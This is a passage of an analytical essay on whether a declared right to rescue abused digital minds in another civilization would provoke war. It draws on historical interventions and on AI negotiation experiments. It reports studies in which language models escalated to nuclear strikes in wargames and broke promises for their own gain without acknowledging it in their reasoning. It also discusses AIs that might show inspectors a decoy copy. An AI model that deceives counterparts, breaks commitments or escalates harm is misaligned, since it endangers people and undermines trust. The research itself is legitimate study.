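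Other models give mixed results. *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2022) finds that interventions which make war less destructive across the board also make it more likely. But *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) finds that failing to intervene can also cause conflict, because nothing deters the attacker. These results depend on assumptions about what each side wants and knows, so we need data to answer the question.

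Data are hard to use because nobody can directly observe what rebels expected before they took up arms. In *Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?*, Gibilisco and Montero try to infer those expectations from how rebels and major powers behaved in the second half of the twentieth century. A summary of the study on the JOP Blog calls earlier assessments inconclusive and compares Bosnia with the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene in communist countries against counterrevolution. No member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had a civil conflict during the Cold War. A standing right may therefore discourage revolt when it promises to help the government, but A's right would promise to help the government's victims.

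### Minds that can't rebel

Kuperman's mechanism requires a group to hear the promise, believe it and take up arms. Many of B's digital minds could do none of this, because their owner controls the machines they run on, so A's promise couldn't provoke them to revolt. We also can't infer much from the counts of past genocides about a host like B, which mistreats its minds for profit or out of cruelty rather than to put down a rebellion.

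Some minds may have more freedom, such as digital workers who run power stations and can talk to outsiders. They might strike or sabotage machines, hoping A would come, much as the KLA hoped for NATO. Late rescue would be a much bigger problem than it was in Bosnia, because if B is 50 light-years away, news of the revolt takes 50 years to reach A and A's ships then need more than 50 years to arrive, while B could delete the rebels in seconds. Minds that understood this would probably not gamble on rescue, but their leaders might if they had copies of themselves hidden elsewhere and could survive a massacre that killed their followers.

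Other parts of the mechanism depend on human politics. Interventions on Earth usually follow press attention, and a veto at the United Nations or a shortage of troops can prevent them. This uncertainty helps keep *r* in the dangerous range, where revolts begin and massacres follow. A civilization that reliably followed a fixed doctrine might push *r* above that range, but only if it could help every group that rebelled. Kuperman counts at least 16 places with major civil violence in the 1990s, more than the world's armies could have handled, and argues that each rescue raises hopes of another.

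### Hiding or deleting the victims

According to Kuperman, some governments that expect intervention keep their violence below the level that would trigger it and deny responsibility, while others kill faster to finish before help arrives. Belgrade held back at first in 1998, then carried out mass expulsions in 1999. B could do either, and digital victims would make both easier.

Suppose B gains 10 from abuse and loses 50 if A punishes it, and A has a 50% chance of discovering open abuse. The expected value of open abuse to B is then 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −15. If B can hide the minds at a loss of 2 and cut the chance of discovery to 10%, the expected value of hidden abuse is 10 − 2 − 0.1 × 50 = 3, so B hides them. Without the declaration, B would have abused them openly and gained 10. The right has left B worse off, but it hasn't helped any victims, and outsiders now know less than before. To make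 B stop, A would have to find hidden minds more than 16% of the time or raise the punishment above 80.

Hiding the minds might not be difficult. B could move them to a remote site, or run them on machines that seem to be doing something else. It could also store them as inactive files when inspectors came near and restart them after the inspectors left, which no human government can do with an ethnic minority.

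If hiding fails, B can delete the minds, which destroys both the victims and much of the evidence. B would be most tempted to do this between A's decision to act and the arrival of A's ships, which could be decades apart. B might even delete minds it had never mistreated if it couldn't predict how A would classify them. Deleting a mind that did dull forced labour but still wanted to live would be a killing that A's doctrine had helped to cause.

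But B can also choose not to create the minds at all. This is probably the most hopeful difference between B and the governments in Kuperman's cases, whose unwanted minorities already existed. If B hears of the right early enough, it may decide that the abuse isn't worth the risk, and then nobody suffers or dies. If it hears only after creating the minds, it already has victims to hide or delete, which gives A another reason to declare the right before civilizations spread out.

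### Staged abuse

Even if the victims can't rebel, other people can try to provoke a rescue. A faction in B might want A's army to overthrow B's government, or campaigners who wanted to free the minds might decide that only a shocking atrocity would bring help. The KLA needed real attacks on villages, and its fighters risked their lives. A faction in B could instead create some suffering minds itself and blame the government, at little risk if nobody traced the minds back to it. It could also fake recordings of torture without creating any minds.

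False reports spread even when the facts are much easier to check than they would be for A. Early press accounts put the deaths in Benghazi in the first days of Libya's uprising at more than 2,000. According to the Belfer Center, Human Rights Watch later documented 233 in the whole country. A would be judging reports from a society it barely understood. If it demanded strong proof, it would ignore some real torture, and if it accepted weak proof, a good forgery could start a war. A rival of B could also forge evidence to make A attack B.

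## Has a right to protect people abroad caused or widened wars between states?

The revolts in Bosnia and Kosovo began inside states. A war between A and B would be more like a war between states, because each side would have its own army and no government above it. European rulers have claimed a right to protect other rulers' subjects for about five centuries, and some of the wars that followed were among the worst in the continent's history. It is harder to tell whether those claims caused the wars or whether rulers who already wanted to fight used them as an excuse.

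### Protecting fellow believers

After the Reformation split western Christianity in the sixteenth century, many rulers had subjects who shared a neighbouring ruler's faith. In *‘If a prince use tyrannie towards his people’* (2011), the historian D. J. B. Trim finds that lawyers and theologians of the time thought outsiders could lawfully act to end extreme tyranny, and that princes sometimes threatened or used force partly on those grounds. An English pamphlet of 1588 held that one prince could cross another's borders "to force him to be content with his owne".

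In 1585 England went to war with Spain over a claimed right to protect people abroad. Elizabeth I sent an army to help Dutch Protestants against their Spanish king, and publicly justified it as the defence of an oppressed people. Three years later the king sent the Armada against England. But Elizabeth also feared a Spanish army just across the Channel, so she had a reason to fight even if she cared nothing for the Dutch.

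Motives were just as mixed in the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people. It began in 1618 as a revolt by Bohemian Protestants within the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German territories under an elected emperor. Denmark joined the fighting in 1625, Sweden in 1630 and France in 1635. Close (2024), reviewing Milton's history in *Patrick Milton. Intervention and State Sovereignty in Central Europe, 1500–1780*, reports that Milton sees the whole war as a series of interventions, each of which prolonged and escalated it. The interveners said they were protecting people from tyrannical lords and that staying out would endanger their own security. The preamble to the 1648 peace treaty, in the translation published by German History in Documents and Images, likewise describes how troubles inside the Empire grew until they involved neighbouring kingdoms, "especially Sweden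 and France".

France was a Catholic power fighting beside Protestant Sweden against a Catholic emperor, so religious sympathy can't explain why it joined the war. It would probably have found another justification for opposing the emperor's family, the Habsburgs. The protective claim may still have prolonged the war, because each new army could use it to present its arrival as a defence of somebody's liberties.

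### The settlement of 1648

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war, was a set of treaties between the Empire and two foreign crowns, France and Sweden. The treaties also settled how the Empire would govern itself and limited what its princes could do to their own subjects. Many people believe the peace made every state sovereign at home and banned outsiders from interfering, but an essay published by Oxford University Press (2014) calls this a myth with very little basis in the treaties.

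*The Myth of Westphalia*, a Duck of Minerva blog post, lists some of those limits. The peace reduced the princes' authority over religion and created non-violent procedures for settling religious disputes. According to *Peace of Westphalia*, an archived Wikipedia article, it also fixed each territory's main religion as it stood on 1 January 1624, and guaranteed Christian minorities the right to worship in private, and in public at set hours. France and Sweden became guarantors of these terms. Milestone Documents' *Treaty of Westphalia* explains that one article required every signatory to defend every part of the peace.

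So the settlement gave outsiders something close to a standing right of intervention, and arguably a duty. Milton thinks it made foreign intervention in the Empire more likely because it gave France and Sweden a ready excuse. But the Empire's princes had accepted the rules as part of a peace, whereas A would declare its right over hosts that had not agreed to it. The rules were also fairly concrete. People could find out which church a town had belonged to in 1624 more easily than A could tell whether B's digital minds were suffering.

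Within the Empire, when a court ruled against a prince, neighbouring princes could enforce the ruling in his territory. They did this most often in very small territories, and they sent commissions more often than armies. Milton's two longest examples, Nassau-Siegen and Mecklenburg-Schwerin, lasted for years. According to Close, the norms of intervention changed little over three centuries, but the results remained unpredictable. This record modestly supports the right, because armed neighbours repeatedly enforced limits on misrule without starting another Thirty Years' War, though usually in territories too weak to resist.

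### When different values lead to war

The political scientist John Owen (2011) collects a much larger set of cases in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*. He counts more than 200 occasions since 1510 on which a state used force to change or preserve another state's form of government, about one every two and a half years. Most fall into three clusters. From the 1520s to the 1680s, states fought to install or protect Catholic, Lutheran or Calvinist rulers. From the 1760s to the 1850s, they fought over whether a state would be a republic or one of two kinds of monarchy, and from the 1910s to the 1980s, over whether it would be communist, fascist or a liberal democracy. States fought many wars outside these periods, but relatively few of this kind.

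These gaps suggest that a difference in values isn't enough to cause a war, because Catholic and Protestant states continued to exist side by side after the first cluster ended. The first gap is also evidence against the view that a legal right to intervene must keep such wars going, since the guarantee of 1648 remained in force throughout that gap.

According to Haas (2012) in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*, Owen thinks the danger comes when people in many countries sort themselves into rival camps and governments fear revolution at home. A leader may then attack a foreign regime to gain an ally and to remove an example that could inspire rebels. *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (Owen, 2002) found that states tended to promote their own institutions and that the targets tended to be unstable already. In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen adds that governments did this because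 they believed it was both right and in their interests.

Haas also describes an "ideological security dilemma". Converting a rival may make a state safer in the long run, but the rival becomes much less secure as soon as it sees the attempt coming, so hostility rises on both sides. The fear can be one-sided. Russia's tsars resisted an alliance with republican France for years, despite strong military reasons for one, because they worried about how the association would affect Russian society. A could likewise feel no threat from B and consider itself peaceful, while B saw A's declared right, and even A's example, as a danger to its own survival.

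Most of Owen's cases weren't rescues. Some interveners were fascist or communist dictatorships, and some were keeping an unpopular government in power. His counts are therefore better evidence about wars over values in general than about a right limited to stopping torture. But they suggest that A should worry if its doctrine starts to look like a plan to make every host resemble A.

### Protection as a pretext

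Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who gave humanitarian intervention its first modern defence, knew in 1625 that greedy rulers would abuse it. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (Goodman, 2006) quotes his reply that a right doesn't end because evil men misuse it, pointing out that pirates also sail the sea. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel objected that Grotius had opened the door to fanaticism and given the ambitious "numberless pretexts".

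Russia's claim to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire is probably the clearest case of a standing right leading to a wider war. Russia read a treaty of 1774 as making it their permanent protector, and in 1853 it demanded that the sultan confirm this. He refused because it would have given the tsar a say over millions of Ottoman subjects. Russia occupied two principalities under the sultan's authority, the Ottomans declared war, and Britain and France joined the Ottoman side in 1854. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers died in the Crimean War. The two empires were quarrelling over the right itself, not responding to a massacre, and Britain and France feared what Russia would do with it. By contrast, after massacres of Christians in Lebanon and Syria in 1860, the European powers agreed that France should send troops, and the troops left the next year without a wider war.

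Sincere protectors can also become conquerors. *Humanitarianism and Humanitarian Intervention*, published in Reviews in History, discusses a collection edited by the historians Brendan Simms and D. J. B. Trim, in which Simms argues that intervention has been the historical norm. Several chapters cover Britain's use of its navy against the African slave trade, which brought it into conflict with France and Portugal. In one chapter, William Mulligan concludes that humanitarianism led many Britons who had doubts about empire to accept its expansion and even demand it. Another chapter covers the United States, which went to war in 1898 to free Cuba from Spain and then crushed resistance to its own rule in the Philippines.

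Hitler's claim in 1938 that he was protecting Germans in Czechoslovakia was a pretext from the start. About three million German speakers lived there, mostly in the Sudetenland border region, and some had real complaints. Hitler told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that the Czechs were persecuting them. But he had already instructed their leader, Konrad Henlein, to make demands that the government in Prague couldn't accept, so no reform would have satisfied Hitler. Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, and less than six months later Germany occupied Prague. The pretext worked partly because it made Hitler's aims look limited, since protecting Germans would have given him no reason to go further.

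Russia made similar claims in three more recent wars. In August 2008 Georgia attacked the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region under Russian protection, and Russia invaded Georgia. Russia justified the invasion partly by the responsibility to protect and alleged a genocide. Russian officials spoke of about 2,000 dead civilians, but Russian investigators later counted 162. *The Unknown Unknowns of Humanitarian War* (Helal, 2017) describes the war as at least partly a response to growing Western influence in countries that Russia considered part of its own sphere. In 2014 President Vladimir Putin said that Russian speakers in Ukraine were in danger, and Russia annexed Crimea. In 2022 he alleged a genocide in Ukraine's Donbas region and launched a full-scale invasion, which killed many times more people than the previous eight years of fighting in Donbas. In March 2022 the International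 Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for the allegation.

This doesn't show that a protective right caused these wars. International law gave Russia no right to protect civilians by force without the Security Council's approval, and Russia invaded anyway. In 2022 Putin also claimed self-defence, which every state accepts as a reason for war. Refusing to recognize a right of intervention therefore removes only one of an aggressor's excuses. Jane Stromseth, a legal scholar whom Goodman cites, counters that another legal basis for force would give determined states another justification to use. An extra justification could matter when the existing excuses are weak, as Russia's were in 1853.

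### Could a legal right make pretexts less dangerous?

Goodman counts more than 133 states, with about 80% of the world's people, that rejected a legal right of unilateral humanitarian intervention in the five years before he wrote. The main objection to such a right was the fear that states would use it as a pretext for war. Goodman argues that legalizing intervention is at least as likely to discourage wars with ulterior motives as to encourage them.

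Goodman's argument starts with a leader who already wants something from another state and needs to justify using force. If the law allowed humanitarian intervention, the leader might cite cruelty instead of some other grievance. That choice can affect the leader's later options. Political scientists have found that leaders sometimes come to believe their own propaganda, or can't abandon it because their supporters believe it. Goodman cites Lord Palmerston, the nineteenth-century British statesman, who sometimes felt he had to act on rhetoric he privately knew was exaggerated. Claims to territory are especially hard to abandon, because hard-liners at home often won't let a leader compromise over land. A leader who has complained only about abuse may find it easier to settle.

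Goodman supports this with studies of disputes between 1816 and 1992 in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. The percentages below are the chances that a dispute escalated into war.

| Parties to the dispute | Over territory | Over foreign policy | Over a regime | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers | 42% | 18% | 6% | 25% |
| A major and a minor power | 48% | 9% | 12% | 21% |
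| Two minor powers | 24% | 5% | 13% | 15% |

In all three rows, disputes over a regime, the closest category to humanitarian disputes, led to war much less often than disputes over territory, though the figure for regime disputes between minor powers isn't statistically significant. The gap is hard to measure, since these percentages make the odds of war between 2 and 12 times higher for territory than for regimes, while another study that Goodman cites puts the ratio at 77. He admits that these studies weren't designed to test claims about pretexts and that his inferences are speculative. Even the Kosovo conflict was coded mainly as a foreign-policy dispute.

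Territorial disputes may be dangerous because states badly want the territory, whatever their leaders say about it. Hitler in 1938 and Putin in 2014 spoke of protecting people and took land, so talk of protection did not reduce their demands. Jack Snyder, whose work on imperial propaganda Goodman relies on, found that leaders who justify expansion as a moral mission can become trapped by that justification too.

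Still, Goodman is right that pretexts constrain the states that use them. If A says it will attack only to stop torture, B can stop the torture, or prove that there isn't any, and A must then find another excuse or back down. This constraint is strongest when A's citizens can check the facts and punish leaders who lie, and weak when A can keep inventing grievances, as Hitler did through Henlein. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also offers Goodman some support, because the American government justified it mainly as protection against weapons of mass destruction. In the few polls that included the question, only small minorities favoured invading to save Iraqis from Saddam Hussein. Fear for their own safety seems to have moved voters much more than concern for strangers, which suggests that humanitarian pretexts may be less useful to aggressors than critics suppose.

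### Three rescues in the 1970s

Supporters of intervention usually point to three wars that ended mass killing. In 1971 Pakistan's army killed hundreds of thousands of people in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and about ten million fled to India. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, India invaded, and the Pakistani forces in the east surrendered within two weeks. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge had caused well over a million deaths by the end of 1978, when Vietnam invaded after repeated Khmer Rouge raids on its villages. Vietnam took the capital in about two weeks. The army of Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, invaded Tanzania in October 1978, and Tanzania drove him out in April 1979.

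None of these became a general war, but all three drew in other powers. The United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal in 1971 as a warning to India, and Libya sent soldiers to fight for Amin. China, an ally of the Khmer Rouge, invaded Vietnam in February 1979, and tens of thousands of people died in a month. In Simms and Trim's collection, Sophie Quinn-Judge calls Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia an undeclared but successful humanitarian intervention, though other governments saw it as an annexation or a Soviet advance. Helal warns that even a well-meant intervention can lead neighbours to protect their allies and a great power to retaliate elsewhere. If B had an ally as strong as A, even a rescue that looked easy could lead that ally to join the war or retaliate elsewhere.

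None of the three interveners relied on an accepted standing right. All three mainly claimed self-defence, and each had suffered an attack or raids. These cases show that rescue is possible without such a right, at least when the killers also threaten their neighbours. They give less reason to expect rescue for victims whose abusers leave everyone else alone, as B might.

They also divided lawyers over whether to change the rules. In 1973 Thomas Franck and Nigel Rodley warned that a law based on the Bangladesh case would let large states oppress their smaller neighbours. Oscar Schachter, another international lawyer, thought it better to forgive an illegal rescue when the need was obvious than to adopt a rule that others could abuse. In *Humanitarian Intervention*, written after American missile strikes on Syria in 2017, Koh asks whether the world can live with this arrangement, in which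 states regularly intervene without a formal legal justification.

Forgiving an illegal rescue afterward leaves less room for pretexts than declaring a right in advance, but Vietnam didn't receive forgiveness after it invaded Cambodia. The United Nations let the Khmer Rouge's representatives keep Cambodia's seat for years. Forgiveness also deters abuse less than a declared right does, because a host has little reason to fear a rescue that requires someone to break the law.

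### Wars and abuses that never happened

Any count of past interventions will miss the abuses that fear of intervention prevented. If a sultan treated a Christian province gently because he feared European warships, historians may find only a peaceful province and never learn why. They also have trouble identifying the wars that a right to protect people abroad would have caused if more states had believed in it.

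The record is also biased in the other direction, because states choose whom to attack. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, no Western army came to help, since that could have started a nuclear war. Interventions against weaker states may look fairly safe partly because governments avoided the dangerous ones.

Suppose that 100 hosts commit grave abuse. Attacking any of the 80 weak ones carries a 2% chance of a much wider war, and attacking any of the 20 strong ones carries a 40% chance. Interveners who attack only weak hosts should expect a wider war in 2% of cases. If a standing right committed them to attacking all 100, they should expect a wider war in almost 10% of cases, mostly from attacking strong hosts. A right that lets interveners choose their targets keeps most of the safety of the human record, but strong hosts would know that they are probably exempt.

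### Equal and unequal powers

Civilizations of roughly equal strength would most resemble Europe's great powers. In Goodman's figures, only about 6% of disputes over regimes between major powers led to war, which is encouraging, but great powers may have picked such disputes carefully. The Thirty Years' War and the Crimean War also show how badly a protective claim can turn out when another strong state sees it as a bid for power. Strong defences wouldn't necessarily keep the peace either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), also by James Fearon, argues that defence had the advantage in Europe from 1648 to 1789, yet wars were more common and on average bloodier than in the century that followed.

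If A were far stronger than B and B had no powerful allies, the war might be short and might not spread. The greater danger would then be what A did after winning. Legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues, in a discussion published by the human-rights organization DAWN, that states too powerful for anyone to hold to account are very likely to use the protection of civilians as a pretext. Much of the history of empire supports him. But European empires had rivals who could exploit their failures and subjects who could rebel. A civilization that could defeat all the others together would have no such rivals. No state has ever been that strong, so we can't learn from human history how such a civilization would use a right to protect other people's minds.

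## Would more capable agents avoid these wars?

Human rulers have often gone to war because they misjudged an enemy or couldn't trust its promises. Future civilizations may leave their diplomacy to AI systems that are much better than people at judging an opponent and at binding themselves to a deal. If so, A might be able to declare a right to protect B's minds and settle every dispute that followed without a war.

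### How AIs could prove what they intend

Clifton suggests two things AGIs could do that human diplomats can't. They could copy themselves and let the other side examine the copies until it understood which commitments they had made. They could also build a joint successor, a new AI whose goal is to carry out the treaty. If A and B both handed it enough power, neither would have to rely on the other's promises.

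In the earlier example of A's secret weapon, each side could have sent a copy of its negotiator into a sealed computer that can transmit only one number. The copies would compare secrets, agree on A's real chance of winning, and send out that figure without the weapon's design. A and B could then make a deal. Clifton reports a 2022 result, obtained with DiGiovanni, that covers cases like this. If agents can disclose secrets on condition that the other side is bound not to misuse them, there is always an equilibrium in which they avoid a wasteful fight.

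Sometimes A would reveal its strength without any such arrangement. Suppose B knows that A's chance of winning is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and thinks each equally likely. If A stays silent, B assumes the average, 0.4, so if A's chance is 0.6, it does better to prove it. Once B expects that, B assumes that a silent A's chance is 0.3, the average of the other two, so A would prove a chance of 0.4 too. B can then infer that a silent A's chance is only 0.2. But this reasoning fails if A can't prove its strength without also showing B how to defeat it.

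These methods wouldn't settle what A and B owe to the minds involved. The copies might be moral patients, so A would have to decide whether it is acceptable to create one for a brief inspection and then delete it. A joint successor would protect B's victims only as far as the treaty did.

### Weapons may come before diplomacy

Clifton doubts that AGIs would always have these tools when they needed them. An AI that others can't read might have to redesign itself before they could inspect it, and a rival could use that time to build weapons. Suppose A, the AI that must redesign itself, is evenly matched with B, so that war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. If the redesign temporarily cut A's chance of winning to 0.35, B could force A to accept a settlement worth only 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. A might prefer to fight before redesigning itself, or to stay unreadable.

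Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive war well before they could design a trustworthy successor, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee where their own commitments would lead. During that time they might be little better than people at avoiding war. Civilizations that meet after millions of years of development should be long past this stage, though commitments made by their early systems could still bind them.

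Some civilizations may always be too complex to summarize or verify. Even simple programs have been hard to read. In a 2013 tournament, programs received each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can now write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But a civilization is far more complicated than a tournament entry, and it could show inspectors a copy that differs from the system in charge.

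Perfect inspection wouldn't prevent every war either, because A and B may bind themselves to incompatible demands before they can inspect each other. Clifton suggests they could prepare for this with layers of conditional commitments. If their first demands clashed, they would move to a second bargaining process, and if that failed, to a third. This could replace many wars with long negotiations, but only if both sides had made such commitments and neither saw them as a chance to demand more at the first stage.

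It also wouldn't be enough for each AI to do what its makers want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that AI agents can serve their own sides faithfully and still come into conflict if those sides have different interests, as A's and B's negotiators would. The report distinguishes this from miscoordination, in which agents with a shared goal fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't. It also criticizes developers for testing AI systems in isolation even though they will soon deal with one another.

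Competition could make agents worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists selection pressures among seven factors that can lead to failure, and Clifton explains how they might produce spite. If training rewards an agent for finishing ahead of its rivals, the agent gains by giving up one point to make a rival lose three. An agent that learned to do this could be extremely capable and still be a dangerous negotiator.

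### A little more credibility can make threats worse

Clifton also warns that AGIs might do more harm if they became somewhat better at making credible commitments. The ability that would let A credibly promise to leave compliant hosts alone would also let B credibly threaten to torture minds unless A met its demands. B might then make more threats.

The illustrative numbers below show how this could happen. They assume that B has 100 opportunities to threaten minds that A cares about.

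| Credibility of B's threats | Threats B makes | Threats A refuses | Threats B carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Moderate | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Almost perfect | 100 | 5 | 5 |

When B's credibility is low, A ignores most threats and B seldom makes them. When it is moderate, B makes many threats, but A doubts B enough to refuse half of them, and minds suffer in 20 cases. When it is almost perfect, A nearly always gives in, so B carries out fewer threats but collects 95 ransoms. Early AI negotiators could easily fall in the middle row if they were better than people at binding themselves but couldn't yet prove it beyond doubt.

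The only support Clifton cites for this warning is unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so outsiders can't check how generally it holds. But similar work has been published on agents that can use resources to simulate each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Kovařík and colleagues that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. B is willing to threaten A's interests, so distrust isn't the only obstacle to their cooperation.

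### Simulated nuclear crises

Nobody can test the agents that might one day negotiate for civilizations, but researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. Payne (2026) recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* that studies from 2024 found older models escalating in fairly simple wargames. In Payne's own simulation, Project Kahn, three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement.

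In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The game's rules explain some of these results, which look very bad for the hopeful case. The models may have escalated largely because that was how to win. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain in territory was the other's loss, so the game had little of the shared saving that makes settlement attractive in the bargaining model. In some scenarios, a model was also told that its opportunity might not come again, which added pressure.

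Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. That would matter a great deal for a standing right, but the evidence is one game per model. Both sides were highly credible when Claude played itself and when GPT-5.2 played itself. The Claude game reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while the GPT-5.2 game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini had low credibility and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. We can't infer from these games whether credibility helps or hurts.

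Deadlines seemed to matter more. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but it escalated sharply and won six of eight when there was one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with deadlines. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, but a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war, and its opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was accidental. If a ship in A's rescue fleet malfunctioned near B's computers, B could likewise mistake the accident for an attack.

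Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked models separate multiple-choice questions. Eight models answered 9,514 prompts five times each, for about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of responses.

Part of the difference from Project Kahn is that a game gives models many chances to strike. If two players each had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, independently of earlier turns, then in a 16-turn game, about the average length in Project Kahn, at least one would use them 48% of the time. That is only half of Payne's figure, so the scenarios and scoring probably explain much of the rest. But the way risk adds up over many disputes is a bad sign for civilizations that would have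 to get along for millions of years, even if the risk in each dispute were very small.

The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect sensible strategy, and they had no human answers for comparison.

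The language a model reasons in can change its decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, with 30 runs per condition, on a board-game scenario in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the enemy couldn't retaliate. In a version where the model's side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. If B tested A's negotiator in one language and then dealt with it in another, B might be badly wrong about what the negotiator would do.

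### Contracts, promises and disarmament

The results are more encouraging when models can make binding agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games that tempt players to cheat, with each model told to maximize its own points. It recorded more than 50,000 decisions. It then added ways to support cooperation. For example, players could sign contracts with payments that depended on what each player did, or delegate their choices to a mediator with a published plan. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

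The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the result after simulated users kept switching to whichever models scored best.

| Support for cooperation | Share of the gain, all models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Records of how partners treated others | 23–32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
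| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contract | 80% | 100% |

This supports the hope that selfish agents will use treaties when treaties work. The mediator resembles a joint successor, since it acts for both sides under rules they can read in advance. But the experimenters' software enforced every contract, and A and B have no equivalent enforcer. The four games also don't test what happens when each side wants the other to yield, as in Chicken.

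Without enforcement, models often break their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in six games, then let each model choose its action privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, usually for their own benefit, and most of the time their written reasoning didn't acknowledge that they were doing so. However, a model may take an assigned promise less seriously than one it made itself.

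Models have also disarmed together. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduced a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards peace. Each year, players earn a point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of military units they keep, according to *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), which uses the game to test translation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) reports that agents built on GPT-4 earned high scores by disarming together but remained easy to exploit. In a game log in *DSGBench* (2025), a model agrees non-aggression pacts with its neighbours, then disbands two units after seeing other powers disband theirs. Disarming works well with a peaceful neighbour, but B might be waiting for A to disarm before attacking.

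None of these experiments directly tests whether a model would advise A to bind itself too soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test this by checking whether models endorse irreversible commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. The tests would start with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between agents, perhaps in Welfare Diplomacy and Project Kahn. The Center's agenda includes no results yet. The Center cautions that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that nobody knows how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones.

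### What can today's models tell us about future civilizations?

Prompted role-play by current models is weak evidence about mature agents. The models had nothing at stake and were often instructed to win or to maximize their own score. Agents negotiating for A and B could think for centuries, and they would know that the war was real. Newer models have already replaced the ones in Project Kahn, as Payne expected. So we can infer almost nothing from the 95% figure about how often civilizations would fight.

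The experiments show that an agent can understand a danger and cause it anyway. In one Project Kahn game, Claude wrote that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then chose an expanded nuclear campaign because it feared that rivals would see restraint as weakness. A human leader might have reasoned the same way. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily have changed its decision, because an agent that cares about its reputation may have a real reason not to back down.

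Comparisons within an experiment are probably more informative than the raw rates. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, the same models with the same selfish instructions went from 7% to 80% of the possible gain once they could sign binding contracts. This suggests that whether A and B can enforce an agreement may matter more than how clever their negotiators are. Greater ability might help them build something that enforces it, such as a joint successor, but they would have to build it before they fought.

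Early systems could have a large effect despite their limited abilities if they make lasting commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed every human, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal that would make later threats less harmful. An early adviser to A could do similar damage by writing an automatic duty to attack into A's constitution before anyone understood which minds could suffer.

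Clifton therefore proposes a manual telling the people who oversee early AI systems which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists keeping humans involved and limiting the power to commit among its directions for research. Such limits would be most useful while AI systems can start a war but can't yet read each other's intentions. A would also have to persuade B to accept the limits, because if A limited only itself, B could still commit first.

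## Could a war of rescue be won across interstellar distances?

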